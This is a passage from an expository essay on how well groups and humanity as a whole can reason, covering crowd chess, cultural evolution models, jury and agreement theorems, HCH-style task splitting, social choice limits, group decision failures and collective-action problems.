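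These people gained 23 points without working together, because their wrong answers tended to differ while their right answers agreed. The method needs a short list of options and a right answer that is more popular than any wrong one. If most people make the same mistake, a bigger group is more likely to make it.

### The world against a champion

Chess allows a larger test because one strong player can play against a crowd. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played a single game over the internet in which anyone could vote on the opposing moves. Microsoft (1999), which hosted the game, counted more than 58,000 voters from over 75 countries. Kasparov played White and moved every 48 hours. The World then had 24 hours to vote, and the move with the most votes was played, even if it fell short of a majority.

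Four young experts, aged 14 to 19, each recommended a move. Voters could choose one of these or propose their own (Microsoft, *World Chess Champion Garry Kasparov Makes First Move Against World Team*, 1999). Marko and Haworth (1999), in *The Kasparov-World Match*, estimate that 90–95% of voters saw only the experts' moves. The rest gathered on an online bulletin board, where 10 to 20 people became regular, respected analysts.

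Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, but the game was close. Michael Nielsen reports in his essay *Kasparov versus the World* that Kasparov often couldn't tell who was winning and put more energy into this game than into any other in his career. None of the World's advisers was as strong as he was, and on one turn 2.4% of the votes were for illegal moves.

Nielsen gives much of the credit to one of the four experts, 15-year-old Irina Krush. She read the bulletin board, corresponded with grandmasters and built a public tree of possible moves and replies, so that people did not waste time on lines that others had already refuted. From move 10 to move 50, the World always played the move she recommended. Anatoly Karpov, a former world champion, had easily beaten an earlier crowd that was much less coordinated.

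A chess player commenting on Nielsen's essay thought the other 58,000 people contributed very little. In his view, the crowd did well because it followed strong players, while the bad votes were split among so many moves that none of them won. He put Krush 300–400 rating points below Kasparov, and Alexander Khalifman, a grandmaster who sent her ideas, about 150 below. Under the standard rating formula, a player 150 points weaker can expect to score about 30% in ordinary games, and the gap probably matters less when both sides have a day to think. The commenter would have bet on three good grandmasters working together to beat Kasparov at this pace.

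Kasparov said much the same, claiming that he had really been playing Krush's management team. Krush rejected this and stressed how much other people had contributed. Nielsen replied that many people made small contributions and quite a few made large ones, but that all of these passed through Krush. Either way, the game is better evidence that organisation helps a group than that numbers do, because the extra people were useful only once somebody had sorted their ideas.

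Poor organisation also contributed a lot to the World's defeat. Marko and Haworth report that an inferior move narrowly won the vote on move 51, amid claims of ballot stuffing. One participant then showed how weak the voting system was by casting 5% of the votes on a later move himself. The World made its decisive mistake on move 54, when another move would apparently have drawn. On move 58, an email failure delayed Krush's recommendation, and the voters chose a move that the analysts knew would lose quickly.

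In Steiner's terms, each vote was a disjunctive task, but the whole game was closer to a conjunctive one, since a single bad move could lose it. A team that avoids a serious mistake on 99% of its moves has about a 61% chance of playing 50 moves without one. A crowd that usually finds excellent moves can therefore lose to a slightly more consistent individual.

In 2025 Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-ranked player, played a similar game on Chess.com against more than 143,000 people. They too had a day to vote on each move. The game ended in a draw after about six weeks, when the World checked Carlsen's king and so reached the same position for the third time.

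Two games are too few to show that larger crowds play better, although 58,000 people lost to Kasparov in 1999 and 143,000 drew with Carlsen in 2025. Draws are common between strong players who have plenty of time. The rules also differed, because Carlsen's game was freestyle chess, which shuffles the back-row pieces at the start and so makes memorised openings much less useful. Chess programs had also become far stronger than any person by 2025, so even a small number of voters who consulted one could have improved the crowd's play. In 1999 both sides used programs openly, and Kasparov could read much of the World's discussion.

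The two games show that a crowd of mostly weak players can stay competitive with one of the best players in history for dozens of moves. They don't show how well humanity could play chess, because nobody tried to recruit the hundred strongest players, pay them to cooperate and give them a secure way to decide on moves.

### The collective brain

A chess crowd exists for a few months, but most of what humanity can do took many generations to work out. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that this accumulated culture explains our species' success better than individual cleverness does. In *Innovation in the Collective Brain* (2016), Michael Muthukrishna and Henrich describe societies as collective brains, in which new ideas come mainly from lucky accidents, small improvements and combinations of existing ideas. They argue that innovation speeds up when more people are in contact, when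 they copy one another more accurately, and when they have more variety to copy from.

Henrich had set out a mathematical version of the argument in 2004. In each generation, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few learners get lucky and surpass their teacher. The change in average skill per generation is:

$$\Delta \bar{z} = -\alpha + \beta\,(0.577 + \ln N)$$

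Here $N$ is the number of learners, $\alpha$ is how far a typical copy falls short, and $\beta$ is how much the copies vary. A larger population is more likely to produce a lucky learner, whom the next generation can copy.

Suppose $\alpha$ is 7 and $\beta$ is 1. In an isolated village of 400 people, average skill falls by about 0.4 points per generation, and a craft such as boatbuilding slowly decays. If eight such villages start learning from one another, $N$ rises to 3,200 and average skill grows by about 1.6 points per generation, even though the people are no cleverer than before.

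The logarithm also implies sharply diminishing returns. Connecting all eight billion people, 2.5 million times as many as in the eight villages, would make skill grow only about ten times as fast. Even this is optimistic, because it assumes everyone can find and learn from the best practitioner on Earth.

Henrich applied the model to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. Archaeologists have found that its people later stopped making bone tools and catching fish, which Henrich attributed to the small number of people left to learn from. Critics reply that simpler tools may have suited the island, and that the evidence linking population size to technology in prehistory is generally weak. Laboratory experiments support the idea more clearly. When Muthukrishna and colleagues had people pass on an image-editing skill through ten "generations",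 those who could learn from five predecessors became much more skilled than those who could learn from one. This is good evidence that connections help people preserve and improve a skill, though the groups were very small.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that humans achieve more than other clever animals largely because our brains are better designed, and less because we belong to a huge collective. As evidence he cites isolated bands of hunter-gatherers, who have impressive skills without belonging to a large society. But he concedes in a note that this evidence is hard to interpret, because even an isolated band inherits knowledge from many earlier generations.

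Henrich's examples of stranded explorers suggest that this concession is important. In 1861 Robert Burke and William Wills ran short of food in the Australian interior and tried to live on nardoo, a fern that local Aboriginal people ate safely. They did not know how to prepare it properly, and both died. They had the same kind of brain as the people around them but lacked a recipe that had taken generations to develop.

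A chimpanzee that grows up in a human home, surrounded by human culture, doesn't learn to read or build a boat. So Bostrom is right that brain design limits what a population can accumulate. But brain design can't explain much of the enormous change in human capabilities since the end of the last ice age, because human brains have changed little over that time.

Bostrom also accepts that numbers matter. He imagines a "MegaEarth" with a million times our population and, if one person in ten billion is a Newton or an Einstein, 700,000 such geniuses alive at once. There is some historical reason to doubt that progress would grow in proportion to population. Europe had fewer than 200 million people when Newton was alive, and today's much larger scientific population has not produced proportionally more Newtons. This comparison is biased against the present because it starts from a place and time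 that people remember for producing a genius, but it fits the diminishing returns in Henrich's model.

If brain design matters most, a single AI with a much better design might overtake humanity. If accumulated culture matters most, the AI would also need what people have already learned and a way to add to it. Today's AI models get much of the written part of this knowledge from their training data, but less of what people pass on by demonstration, as the Aboriginal cooks did with nardoo.

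## How well could humanity reason if it were ideally organised?

Nobody has found the best way to organise ten thousand people, let alone eight billion, so any estimate of humanity's potential performance must rest partly on theory. Several theorems describe how well idealised groups could vote, average their guesses or reach agreement through discussion. Real people meet some of the theorems' assumptions much better than others, so the assumptions matter as much as the conclusions.

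### Voting

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, studied a group that votes between two answers, one of which is right. He assumed that every member has the same chance $p$ of being right, that $p$ is above one half, and that the members' errors are independent. The majority in a group of $n$ people, where $n$ is odd, is then right with probability:

$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

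This probability rises with $n$ and approaches 1. If each member is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 75% of the time in a group of 11 and about 98% in a group of 101. With 1,001 members, the majority would be wrong less than once in a billion votes. Humanity would almost never be wrong on any yes-or-no question that people answer correctly slightly more than half the time.

The assumption that voters are independent is the problem. A secret ballot stops them from influencing one another, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that they still make the same mistakes if they rely on the same witnesses, concepts or methods.

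Suppose everyone on a panel reads the same laboratory report, which is misleading one time in five. When the report is sound, each member has a two-in-three chance of being right. When it is misleading, each has a one-in-three chance. Individual members are still right 60% of the time, since 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3 = 0.6, but the group does much worse than Condorcet's theorem predicts:

| Group size | Independent errors | One shared report |
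|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 11 | 75% | 73% |
| 101 | 98% | 80% |
| 8 billion | almost 100% | 80% |

If everyone in a very large group relies on the same report, and that report is sound 80% of the time, the group is right exactly when the report is sound, so its accuracy levels off at 80%. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved a general version of this result, in which large crowds do better than small ones but remain fallible.

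Better organisation can raise the limit on how often a group is right, even when adding voters can't. If the eight billion people formed three panels, each with a report from a different laboratory, and followed whichever answer at least two panels supported, they would be right about 90% of the time. This only works if the laboratories make their mistakes independently, which they might not if they all used the same faulty instrument.

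Majority voting also wastes ability when some members are much better than others. If an expert who is right 90% of the time votes with two colleagues who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right only 79% of the time. The best rule for independent voters gives each one a weight of $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the voter's probability of being right. Under this rule, it would take six such colleagues, all disagreeing with the expert, to outvote her. An ideally organised humanity would therefore need good records of who is usually right about what.

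### Averaging

When a group has to estimate a number, its members can average their guesses. The diversity prediction theorem, which the social scientist Scott Page popularised, gives the error of that average. If $\theta$ is the true value, $s_i$ is person $i$'s guess and $c$ is the average guess, then:

$$(c-\theta)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (s_i-\theta)^2 \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (s_i-c)^2$$

The crowd's squared error equals the average squared error of its members minus the spread of their guesses, which Page calls diversity.

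Suppose three engineers guess that a repair will take 80, 110 and 125 days, and it takes 100. Their squared errors are 400, 100 and 625, which average 375. Their guesses average 105 days and have a variance of 350. The squared error of the average guess equals the average squared error minus the variance, or 375 − 350 = 25. The average guess is therefore off by 5 days, while the best single guess is off by 10.

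If the engineers had all used the same optimistic handbook and guessed 75, 80 and 85, their average squared error would have been a little higher, at about 417. But the spread would have been only about 17, so the crowd would have been off by 20 days. Averaging would not have removed the handbook's optimism, because it removes only the mistakes on which people differ.

The theorem doesn't imply that a group should seek out more diverse guesses, because a new guess can add more to the average error than to the spread. If a fourth person joins the original three engineers and guesses 200 days, the spread rises from 350 to about 1,955, but the crowd's error also rises, from 5 days to almost 29. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) criticises how people have used mathematics, including this theorem, to argue for diversity.

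### Diverse teams and able teams

Lu Hong and Scott Page made the best-known argument of that kind in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). They simulated a search for the highest of 2,000 random values arranged in a circle. Each simulated problem solver is a list of three different step lengths between 1 and 20. For example, the solver (12, 4, 13) looks 12 places ahead and moves there if the value is higher, then does the same with 4 and 13, and repeats the cycle until none of the three steps leads to a higher value. In a team, each member continues from where the previous one got stuck.

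Hong and Page ranked 6,840 possible problem solvers by how well they did alone, then compared a team of the ten best with a team of ten picked at random. The random team did better. In the University of Michigan's *Diverse group is the best solution for problem-solving tasks* (2004), Page said this was because the best problem solvers tend to think alike and so get stuck in the same places.

Hong and Page also proved a theorem to explain the result. Abigail Thompson (2014), in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, argued that it is trivial. The theorem assumes that no problem solver always succeeds alone, that wherever one gets stuck, another can find an improvement, and that copies of the same problem solver add nothing. These assumptions almost immediately imply that a team containing everyone always succeeds, while a team made up of copies of the best problem solver sometimes fails.

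The proof also depends on these copies, so it compares teams that no employer has to choose between. In Thompson's example with six different problem solvers, the "diverse" team is 50 random draws from the six, which almost certainly include all of them. The "able" team is the best 50 of 10,000 draws, which are almost certainly 50 copies of the same solver.

Thompson reproduced Hong and Page's simulation but attributed its result to randomness, which often improves search procedures. She built teams with the highest possible score on their measure of diversity, which compares two lists position by position. These teams did worse than the median random team.

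However, the teams that Thompson lists suggest that diversity did matter, in a way this measure misses. Her ten best problem solvers have only 10 different step lengths between them, while her sample random team has 19 of the possible 20. A team gets stuck only where none of its step lengths leads upwards, so the random team has many more ways to escape. The measure compares step lengths position by position, so a team could get the maximum score with only ten step lengths by arranging them as (1, 2, 3), (2, 3, 4) and so on, up to (10, 1, 2).

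A more serious problem with applying the result to people is that the simulated problem solvers barely differ in general ability, so little is lost by not choosing the best ones. When the values around the circle are random, no step length is better than another in general, and the "best" problem solvers are mostly lucky. Surgeons and mathematicians, by contrast, differ in skill that carries over from one problem to the next.

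In *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* (2022), Reijula and Kuorikoski replicated the models and concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that the models give no reliable evidence of when it does. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* changes the assumptions to make the comparison fairer and derives the opposite theorem, that ability trumps diversity.

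In *Making the Difference*, Page argues more generally that different tools can achieve more together than separately. That is plausible whether or not the theorem holds, and it gives an ideal organiser a reason to choose people for what they would add to the team. But the mathematics doesn't show how much humanity would gain from this.

### Talking until everyone agrees

Votes and averages use only people's conclusions, so a group might do better if its members could discuss their reasons. In 1976 the economist Robert Aumann proved that two people who start with the same beliefs and then learn different things must have the same current estimate if each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end.

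The theorem assumes that both people are honest and update their beliefs perfectly by the rules of probability. It also assumes a "common prior", meaning they would have assigned the same probability to everything before their evidence differed. Neither person needs to know what evidence the other has.

Two people can reach this state by announcing their estimates in turn. Bob revises his estimate after hearing Alice's, Alice revises hers after hearing Bob's revision, and so on. As *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) recounts, John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis proved in 1982 that the process ends in agreement if the world has finitely many possible states. They did not rule out that it could take extremely long.

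Scott Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005), expected to find that it would, and found the opposite. For two people to agree to within $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, the number of messages they need is at most of the order of:

$$\frac{1}{\delta\,\varepsilon^2}$$

The two people need on the order of 1,000 messages, each of which can be as short as two bits, to agree to within 10 percentage points with 90% probability. The number doesn't depend on how much either person knows, so two people with a lifetime of different experience need no more messages than two people whose knowledge differs by a single fact.

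Aaronson extended the result to $N$ people who can pass messages only to their contacts. If a chain of at most $d$ contacts links any two of them, they need on the order of $Nd^2/(\delta\varepsilon^2)$ messages in total. For eight billion people with $d = 6$ and the same accuracy, this comes to about 36,000 messages per person, ignoring an unspecified constant factor. At one message a minute, everyone on Earth would spend 15 working weeks on a single question, which is a lot of time but could be reasonable if the question were important enough.

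The thinking between messages is much harder. Aaronson gave a procedure that lets people with limited computing power imitate perfect reasoners, but the number of steps grows exponentially in $1/(\delta^3\varepsilon^6)$. At the accuracy above, that exponent is on the order of a billion. Aaronson called the procedure impractical, though he expected that others could improve it.

A group can also agree without using much of what its members know. Suppose Alice and Bob each look at one playing card from separate shuffled packs, and want to know whether the colours match. Each sees only their own card, so each says 50%. They agree at once and have no reason to revise their estimates, although they could have settled the question by naming their cards.

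*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) notes that Aaronson's result leaves open under what conditions an agreed estimate is roughly correct. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) gives a partial answer. In the decision problems it studies, the value of reaching agreement in Aumann's way falls exponentially as the problem requires more communication. An ideally organised group would therefore have to share evidence as well as opinions, and sharing evidence takes far more time.

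### Splitting a question into small pieces

A group can save that time if nobody has to see all the evidence. In 2016 the AI researcher Paul Christiano described an imaginary arrangement in which a person can answer a hard question by putting smaller questions to copies of himself, who can consult further copies, and so on. He called it HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH", and meant it as a way to specify what a person would conclude after a great deal of thought, and as a possible model for building AI systems.

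The same structure could in principle organise real people. Suppose each person spends ten minutes splitting a question into five smaller ones and, once the answers come back, ten minutes combining them. A tree with 15 levels would involve about 7.6 billion people and finish in under five hours. If every hard question could be split like this, humanity's potential would be enormous.

But somebody who has never studied calculus can't learn it in ten minutes, and may not know which smaller questions to ask. Christiano's later version lets the copies message one another and use a shared memory, so that knowledge can build up. *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, objects that no consistent choice of details seems to make the whole scheme work.

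The research organisation Ought tested a simpler form of the idea with people in 2018. *Solving math problems by relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) describes how 103 programmers worked on mathematical programming puzzles in ten-minute turns. Each programmer read the notes and code that earlier ones had left, added something and passed the puzzle on. They started 40 puzzles, spent 48 hours on them in total and solved four.

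One of these players working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle, and so might have solved between 32 and 144 puzzles in 48 hours of work. Goldhaber and Evans stress that the comparison is rough, because the players were new to the method and spread thinly across the puzzles, only 25 of which had more than five players.

How the relays failed is more informative than the score. On one puzzle, a mistake in a single line of code was still there at the end of a chain of 41 players, probably because nobody could understand the whole program well enough in ten minutes to find it. One player recalled spending a whole turn reading ten pages of notes that gave no clear next step. The same player made the most progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

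A relay forms a chain rather than a tree like HCH. Ought (2020) came closer to a tree in an experiment with film reviews. One expert read a whole review, made a true or false claim about it, and argued for the claim using smaller claims and short quotations. A second expert supplied quotations against it. Other participants each judged one step of the argument without seeing the rest, and the claim passed only if every step did.

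When participants saw only the claim, they guessed correctly for 20 of 51 reviews, no better than chance. With the full argument split into steps, the method correctly classified 34 of 49 claims (69%). Ten of the 11 claims it accepted were true, but it rejected 14 of the 24 true claims.

This is weak evidence that people can check an argument that none of them has seen in full, because Ought chose the cut-offs for accepting a step after seeing the data, and two other reasonable settings gave 59% and 55%. Participants also had to make about 32 judgements per claim to decide something that one person could normally settle by reading the review.

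Splitting failed most clearly when the meaning was spread across the whole text. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the reviewer called the characters "kids" and "brats", and a judge who saw only these words could reasonably believe the claim. The rest of the review made clear that the characters were immature adults, but only through scattered remarks that no short quotation could capture. In another case, a paragraph conveyed that a film was good, although no single sentence in it did.

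Larger trees might handle such cases, as Ought suggested, but more steps also give the judges more chances to reject a true claim by mistake.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), an AI system split each question into an average of about nine pieces and passed the fifth it was unsure about to people. This was the only arrangement in the study to score above 0% on questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test. The study suggests a similar condition for success, as splitting helped when people could look up the answer to each piece separately.

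People can also collaborate on problems that don't split so neatly. According to Scientific American, the mathematician Timothy Gowers asked in January 2009 whether readers of his blog could solve such a problem by posting comments. They found a new proof of a difficult theorem within weeks. Each of them could read the entire discussion, which HCH is designed to make unnecessary. This worked for a few dozen mathematicians but would not work for a million, because nobody could read everything they wrote.

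### Limits that organisation can't remove

Even a group with unlimited goodwill faces some logical limits. One arises when members want different things. Suppose three people rank three plans, A, B and C. The first prefers A to B to C, the second B to C to A, and the third C to A to B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so majority voting gives the group no best plan.

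The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no voting rule fully solves this problem. With three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking while meeting three modest conditions: if everyone prefers one option to another, the group must too; the group's ranking of two options must depend only on how members rank those two; and no single member may dictate the result.

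Arrow's theorem makes it hard to say what humanity as a whole wants, but it limits humanity's capability less than one might expect. It applies to rules that combine people's rankings, so a rule may escape it if people can also say how strongly they feel. Good rules also exist when the options lie along a line and everyone prefers options closer to their favourite, as they might with the size of a budget. Most importantly, when people agree on how to score a task, they all rank the results the same way, so the theorem doesn't stop them from, for example, building a bridge they all want.

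A related problem affects questions of fact. Suppose three engineers must decide whether a blocked drain caused a leak. It did if the drain is blocked and a blockage there could cause such a leak.

| | Is the drain blocked? | Could that cause the leak? | Did it cause the leak? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Engineer 2 | yes | no | no |
| Engineer 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

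Each engineer is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit call this the discursive dilemma. They proved in 2002 that the problem extends beyond majority voting, because no rule that treats all members alike and all statements alike can turn every combination of consistent individual views into a complete and consistent group view.

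A group can avoid the contradiction by voting only on the premises and deducing the conclusion, or by voting only on the conclusion. Neither method has every property the group might want, but the choice can greatly affect how often the group is right. Suppose 101 people each have an independent 60% chance of being right about each of two premises, and both premises are true. The majority gets both premises right about 96% of the time. But each person accepts both premises, and therefore the conclusion, only 36% of the time, so a direct vote on the conclusion would be right about once in 500 attempts.

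Time imposes another limit. Some steps can't begin until others have finished, and extra people don't speed them up. The computer scientist Gene Amdahl described the effect for computers in 1967. If a proportion $P$ of a job can be shared among $N$ workers and the rest must happen in sequence, the largest possible speed-up is:

$$S(N) = \frac{1}{(1-P) + P/N}$$

*Kernelization of Discrete Optimization Problems on Parallel Architectures* (2022) gives the example of a 20-hour job with one hour of sequential work, so that $P = 0.95$. A hundred workers could finish it in 1.19 hours, almost 17 times as fast as one. Eight billion workers would still need at least an hour, so they could be at most 20 times as fast as one.

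Real teams usually gain less than Amdahl's law predicts, because the formula ignores the time they spend coordinating. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) measured this in teams of AI models, which stayed below Amdahl's limit even on jobs that were easy to share. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same formula to people working with AI. It assumes that one person has to think through the parts of a job that need new ideas, so it treats those parts as sequential.

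That assumption is probably too strict for humanity as a whole, since many people can look for the same new idea at once. But when each idea builds on the one before, people still have to find them in order. *The Novelty Bottleneck* also mentions Gustafson's law as a counterpoint. Under this law, extra workers can do more jobs in the same time even if they can't finish one job sooner. Eight billion people could run a million clinical trials at once, but they would have to wait two years to learn whether a vaccine still protects people after two years.

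### How far to idealise

These results describe very different kinds of ideal humanity. In the least idealised, people keep their present motives and abilities but work under better institutions. They form separate panels with separate evidence, give more weight to members with good records, and vote on premises before conclusions. This clearly describes human beings, because people only have to follow the rules, and some groups already follow similar ones.

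On the next rung there is no conflict. Everyone wants the right answer and shares what they know, as is assumed in HCH, which uses copies of one person. A few dozen mathematicians working on a proof may come close to this for some weeks. It is much harder to imagine eight billion people doing it, since they would have to stop competing for money, status and territory. The benchmarks of Genewein et al. and Ngo are both close to this rung.

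The third rung removes bias, and at this point the benchmark no longer describes real people. A mild version would train people to avoid familiar errors, but that belongs with better institutions. Aumann's theorem requires people who draw exactly the right conclusion from everything they hear. If Bob thinks there is a 5% chance of a useful quantum computer by 2050 and Alice tells him she thinks it is 90%, she should expect his next estimate to be 90% on average, but real conversations rarely go like that.

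People also could not learn to reason this way by trying harder. Aaronson points out that someone uncertain about 10,000 yes-or-no facts would have to assign probabilities to $2^{10{,}000}$ possible states of the world. Unlike the first two rungs, this one involves replacing people rather than changing how they deal with one another.

The highest level of idealisation also gives people unlimited time to reflect. With enough paper, a person could then carry out by hand any calculation that a computer can, including every step of an AI program. If the program needed a trillion operations to produce one word, a person doing one operation a second would take about 32,000 years per word, but would eventually write exactly what the AI wrote. No AI running on an ordinary computer could therefore exceed humanity's potential under this definition. A meaningful comparison has to limit how much time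 people get.

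## How far does humanity fall short of its potential, and why?

If people kept their present abilities and changed only how they deal with one another, their gain would depend on how much they lose now. Psychologists have measured some of these losses in small groups doing simple tasks, and economists have estimated a few others for whole countries, with much less certainty. The losses that probably matter most, such as those from wars and missed discoveries, are the hardest to quantify.

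### Effort

In the 1880s Max Ringelmann, a French agricultural engineer, measured how hard people could pull a load alone and together. In the usually cited figures, quoted in *Many Hands Make Light the Work* (Latané, Williams and Harkins, 1979), one person pulled 63 kg on average, three pulled 160 kg, and eight pulled 248 kg, only 49% of the sum of their solo efforts. *Ringelmann rediscovered* (Kravitz and Martin, 1986), which draws on the original article, reports that Ringelmann mainly blamed poor coordination, although he knew that motivation could matter too.

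*The Ringelmann Effect* (Ingham, Levinger and colleagues, 1974) separated reduced effort from poor coordination by blindfolding people and letting them think that others were pulling on the same rope when nobody was. Poor coordination can't affect someone who is pulling alone, but people still pulled only 90% as hard as usual when they believed they had one partner, and 85% when they believed they had more. Real groups of six reached 78% of the sum of their solo efforts, so most of the loss in this experiment came from reduced effort.

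Latané and colleagues then had students clap and shout as loudly as they could. Pairs produced 71% of the sum of their individual sound pressures, groups of four 51% and groups of six 40%. Much of the shortfall arises because sound waves from different people are out of step and partly cancel, so the pressure from $n$ equally loud people grows only with $\sqrt{n}$. Even if nobody held back, groups of two, four and six would therefore produce about 71%, 50% and 41% of the sum, almost exactly the measured values.

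Their second experiment gives better evidence of lost effort. The 36 students wore blindfolds and headphones that played a recording of people shouting, so they couldn't tell whether anyone else had joined in. Students who were shouting alone produced 82% of their usual sound pressure when they thought they had one partner, and 74% when they thought they had five. In real groups of six, the figure was 36%. Latané and colleagues attributed about half of the loss to reduced effort and half to poor coordination, but acoustics could account for all of the coordination loss, and no organisation could recover a loss caused by acoustics.

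Lost effort in the two blindfold experiments was therefore an estimated 10% to 26%, on tasks that gave people little reason to care about the result. One explanation is that when a group of $n$ people shares a reward equally and nobody can see who did what, each member gets back only $1/n$ of what extra effort produces. If so, the loss should depend on the group's rules, and Latané and colleagues give two farming examples that suggest it does. On Soviet collective farms, families' private plots took up less than 1% of the land but produced 21% of the output by value. This exaggerates the difference in effort, since families used the plots for expensive food such as meat and vegetables. Israeli kibbutzim were also collective, yet in 1963 their cows gave 21% more milk than the rest of the country's herds.

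### Facts that never come up

In the choice between Anna and Ben, the committee picked the weaker candidate despite knowing enough to pick the better one. Psychologists would call this a "hidden profile". Stasser and Titus (1985) introduced this experimental design in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*. They asked groups of four students to choose between three imaginary candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while B and C had four of each. When every member had read all of these points, 83% of the 18 groups chose A.

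In another 38 groups, each member read all four of A's bad points but only two of his eight good ones. Every member had a different two, so each group still knew all eight between them. Only 18% of these groups chose A, even though the experimenters had warned everyone that other members might know things they didn't. Discussion didn't help. About 23% of the members preferred A before it, and about 19% did afterwards.

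Later studies have mostly found the same. Lu, Yuan and McLeod's 2012 meta-analysis of 65 of them, described in *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021), found that groups made better decisions when they discussed more of the information that only individual members had, with a correlation of 0.56. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* reports that groups were also eight times less likely to find the best option when it was hidden in this way than when everyone had all the facts.

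Many groups would still choose wrongly even if their members shared every fact, because people judge new facts by whether they support the choice they have already made. In *Beyond group-level explanations for the failure of groups to solve hidden profiles*, Faulmüller, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2010) gave individuals all the information after they had formed a first preference. Based on how often these people stuck to the wrong candidate, the researchers estimated that almost half of all groups would fail even if members shared everything they knew.

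Faulty memory also hurts group decisions. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, the experimenters gave group members the same goal and paid them for the right choice, but most groups still chose wrongly. Members usually corrected each other's mistakes about facts they had all read, but nobody could correct a mistake about a fact that only one person had seen.

Some of these losses seem easy to recover. In an experiment that Nicholson and colleagues describe, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt told some groups to exchange facts before anyone named a favourite. Of these groups, 40% found the best option, compared with 7% of the groups that started by sharing their preferences.

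We can't infer from these experiments how many real decisions go wrong because people don't share what they know. The experimenters distribute the facts so that nearly everyone starts with the wrong preference, and nobody knows how often a cabinet or a company board is in that position. When the facts everyone knows support the right answer, a group loses little by discussing only those.

### Copying

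A group can also lose accuracy if its members copy one another's mistakes. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, asked 144 students in Zurich factual questions, such as how many murders there were in Switzerland in 2006. In sessions of 12, the students answered each question five times and were paid for every answer that came close. Before answering again, they saw the others' previous guesses on some questions, the average of those guesses on others, and neither on the rest.

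When students could see the other guesses, their own moved closer together, but the error of the group's combined guess did not fall significantly. Lorenz and colleagues conclude that social influence undermines the wisdom of crowds. Their data suggest instead that seeing the other guesses made individuals more accurate on average and left the crowd's accuracy roughly unchanged. By the diversity prediction theorem, if the spread of guesses shrinks and the crowd's error stays the same, the average individual error must have fallen.

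The students also became more confident, which is more worrying. A minister who hears nearly the same number from 12 experts may take this as strong evidence, even though the experts have been reading one another's reports.

Discussion can improve estimates more than showing people numbers can. In *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*, Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014) let groups of eight to ten students chat online for 90 seconds about each of 16 questions. The students' second guesses were significantly more accurate than their first on 12 questions. Students who guessed twice on their own didn't improve on any.

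In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) offer an explanation for such conflicting results, based on four earlier experiments with 2,885 people. When a few first guesses are far too high, they distort a simple average, and the group does better if some members have more influence than others. When the first guesses are evenly spread, the group does better if everyone has equal influence. Copying therefore does not always make a group less accurate.

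### Deals that nobody makes

Lost effort becomes a much bigger problem when the group is a whole society. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that large groups often fail to pursue aims that all their members share. Suppose 1,000 farms pollute the same river. A filter costs a farm $100 and brings $1,000 of benefits, spread evenly across all the farms. If every farm installed one, each would be $900 better off. But a farmer who installs a filter spends $100 and gets back only $1 of its benefits, so nobody does.

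Olson thought such groups needed either compulsion or a private reward for taking part. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom later documented many fisheries, forests and irrigation systems whose users had written and enforced their own rules, so failure isn't inevitable. Her successful cases were mostly local, though, and eight billion people would find it much harder to watch one another.

War is a more dramatic case of a missed deal. Fearon (1995) argues in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that because fighting is destructive, there should usually be a settlement both sides would prefer. Suppose two countries dispute a territory worth 100 to each of them. Country A has a 60% chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 10 in the fighting, whoever wins. A can then expect 60 − 10 = 50 from a war, and B can expect 40 − 10 = 30. Any division that gives A between 50 and 70 leaves both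 better off than a war, which would destroy 20 in total.

Fearon gave two main reasons why reasonable leaders might fight anyway. First, each side knows more than the other about its own strength and determination, and has an incentive to exaggerate both. Second, the sides may be unable to commit themselves to an agreement. For example, a country that is growing stronger can't credibly promise not to demand more in ten years, so its rival may prefer to attack now. Fearon also considered disputes over things that can't be divided, such as a holy site. Powell (2006) replied that these are commitment problems too, since the two sides could draw lots if each trusted the loser to accept the result.

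It is unclear how much of this loss better institutions could recover. *Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2024) concludes that no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace when the two sides have different information about the balance of power. In the example, humanity would save the full 20 if it had no conflict, but less if it changed only its rules and kept its present motives and secrets. The amounts at stake are large in either case. Governments spent about $2.7 trillion on their armed forces in 2024, or 2.5% of global output, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, and that figure leaves out everything that wars destroy.

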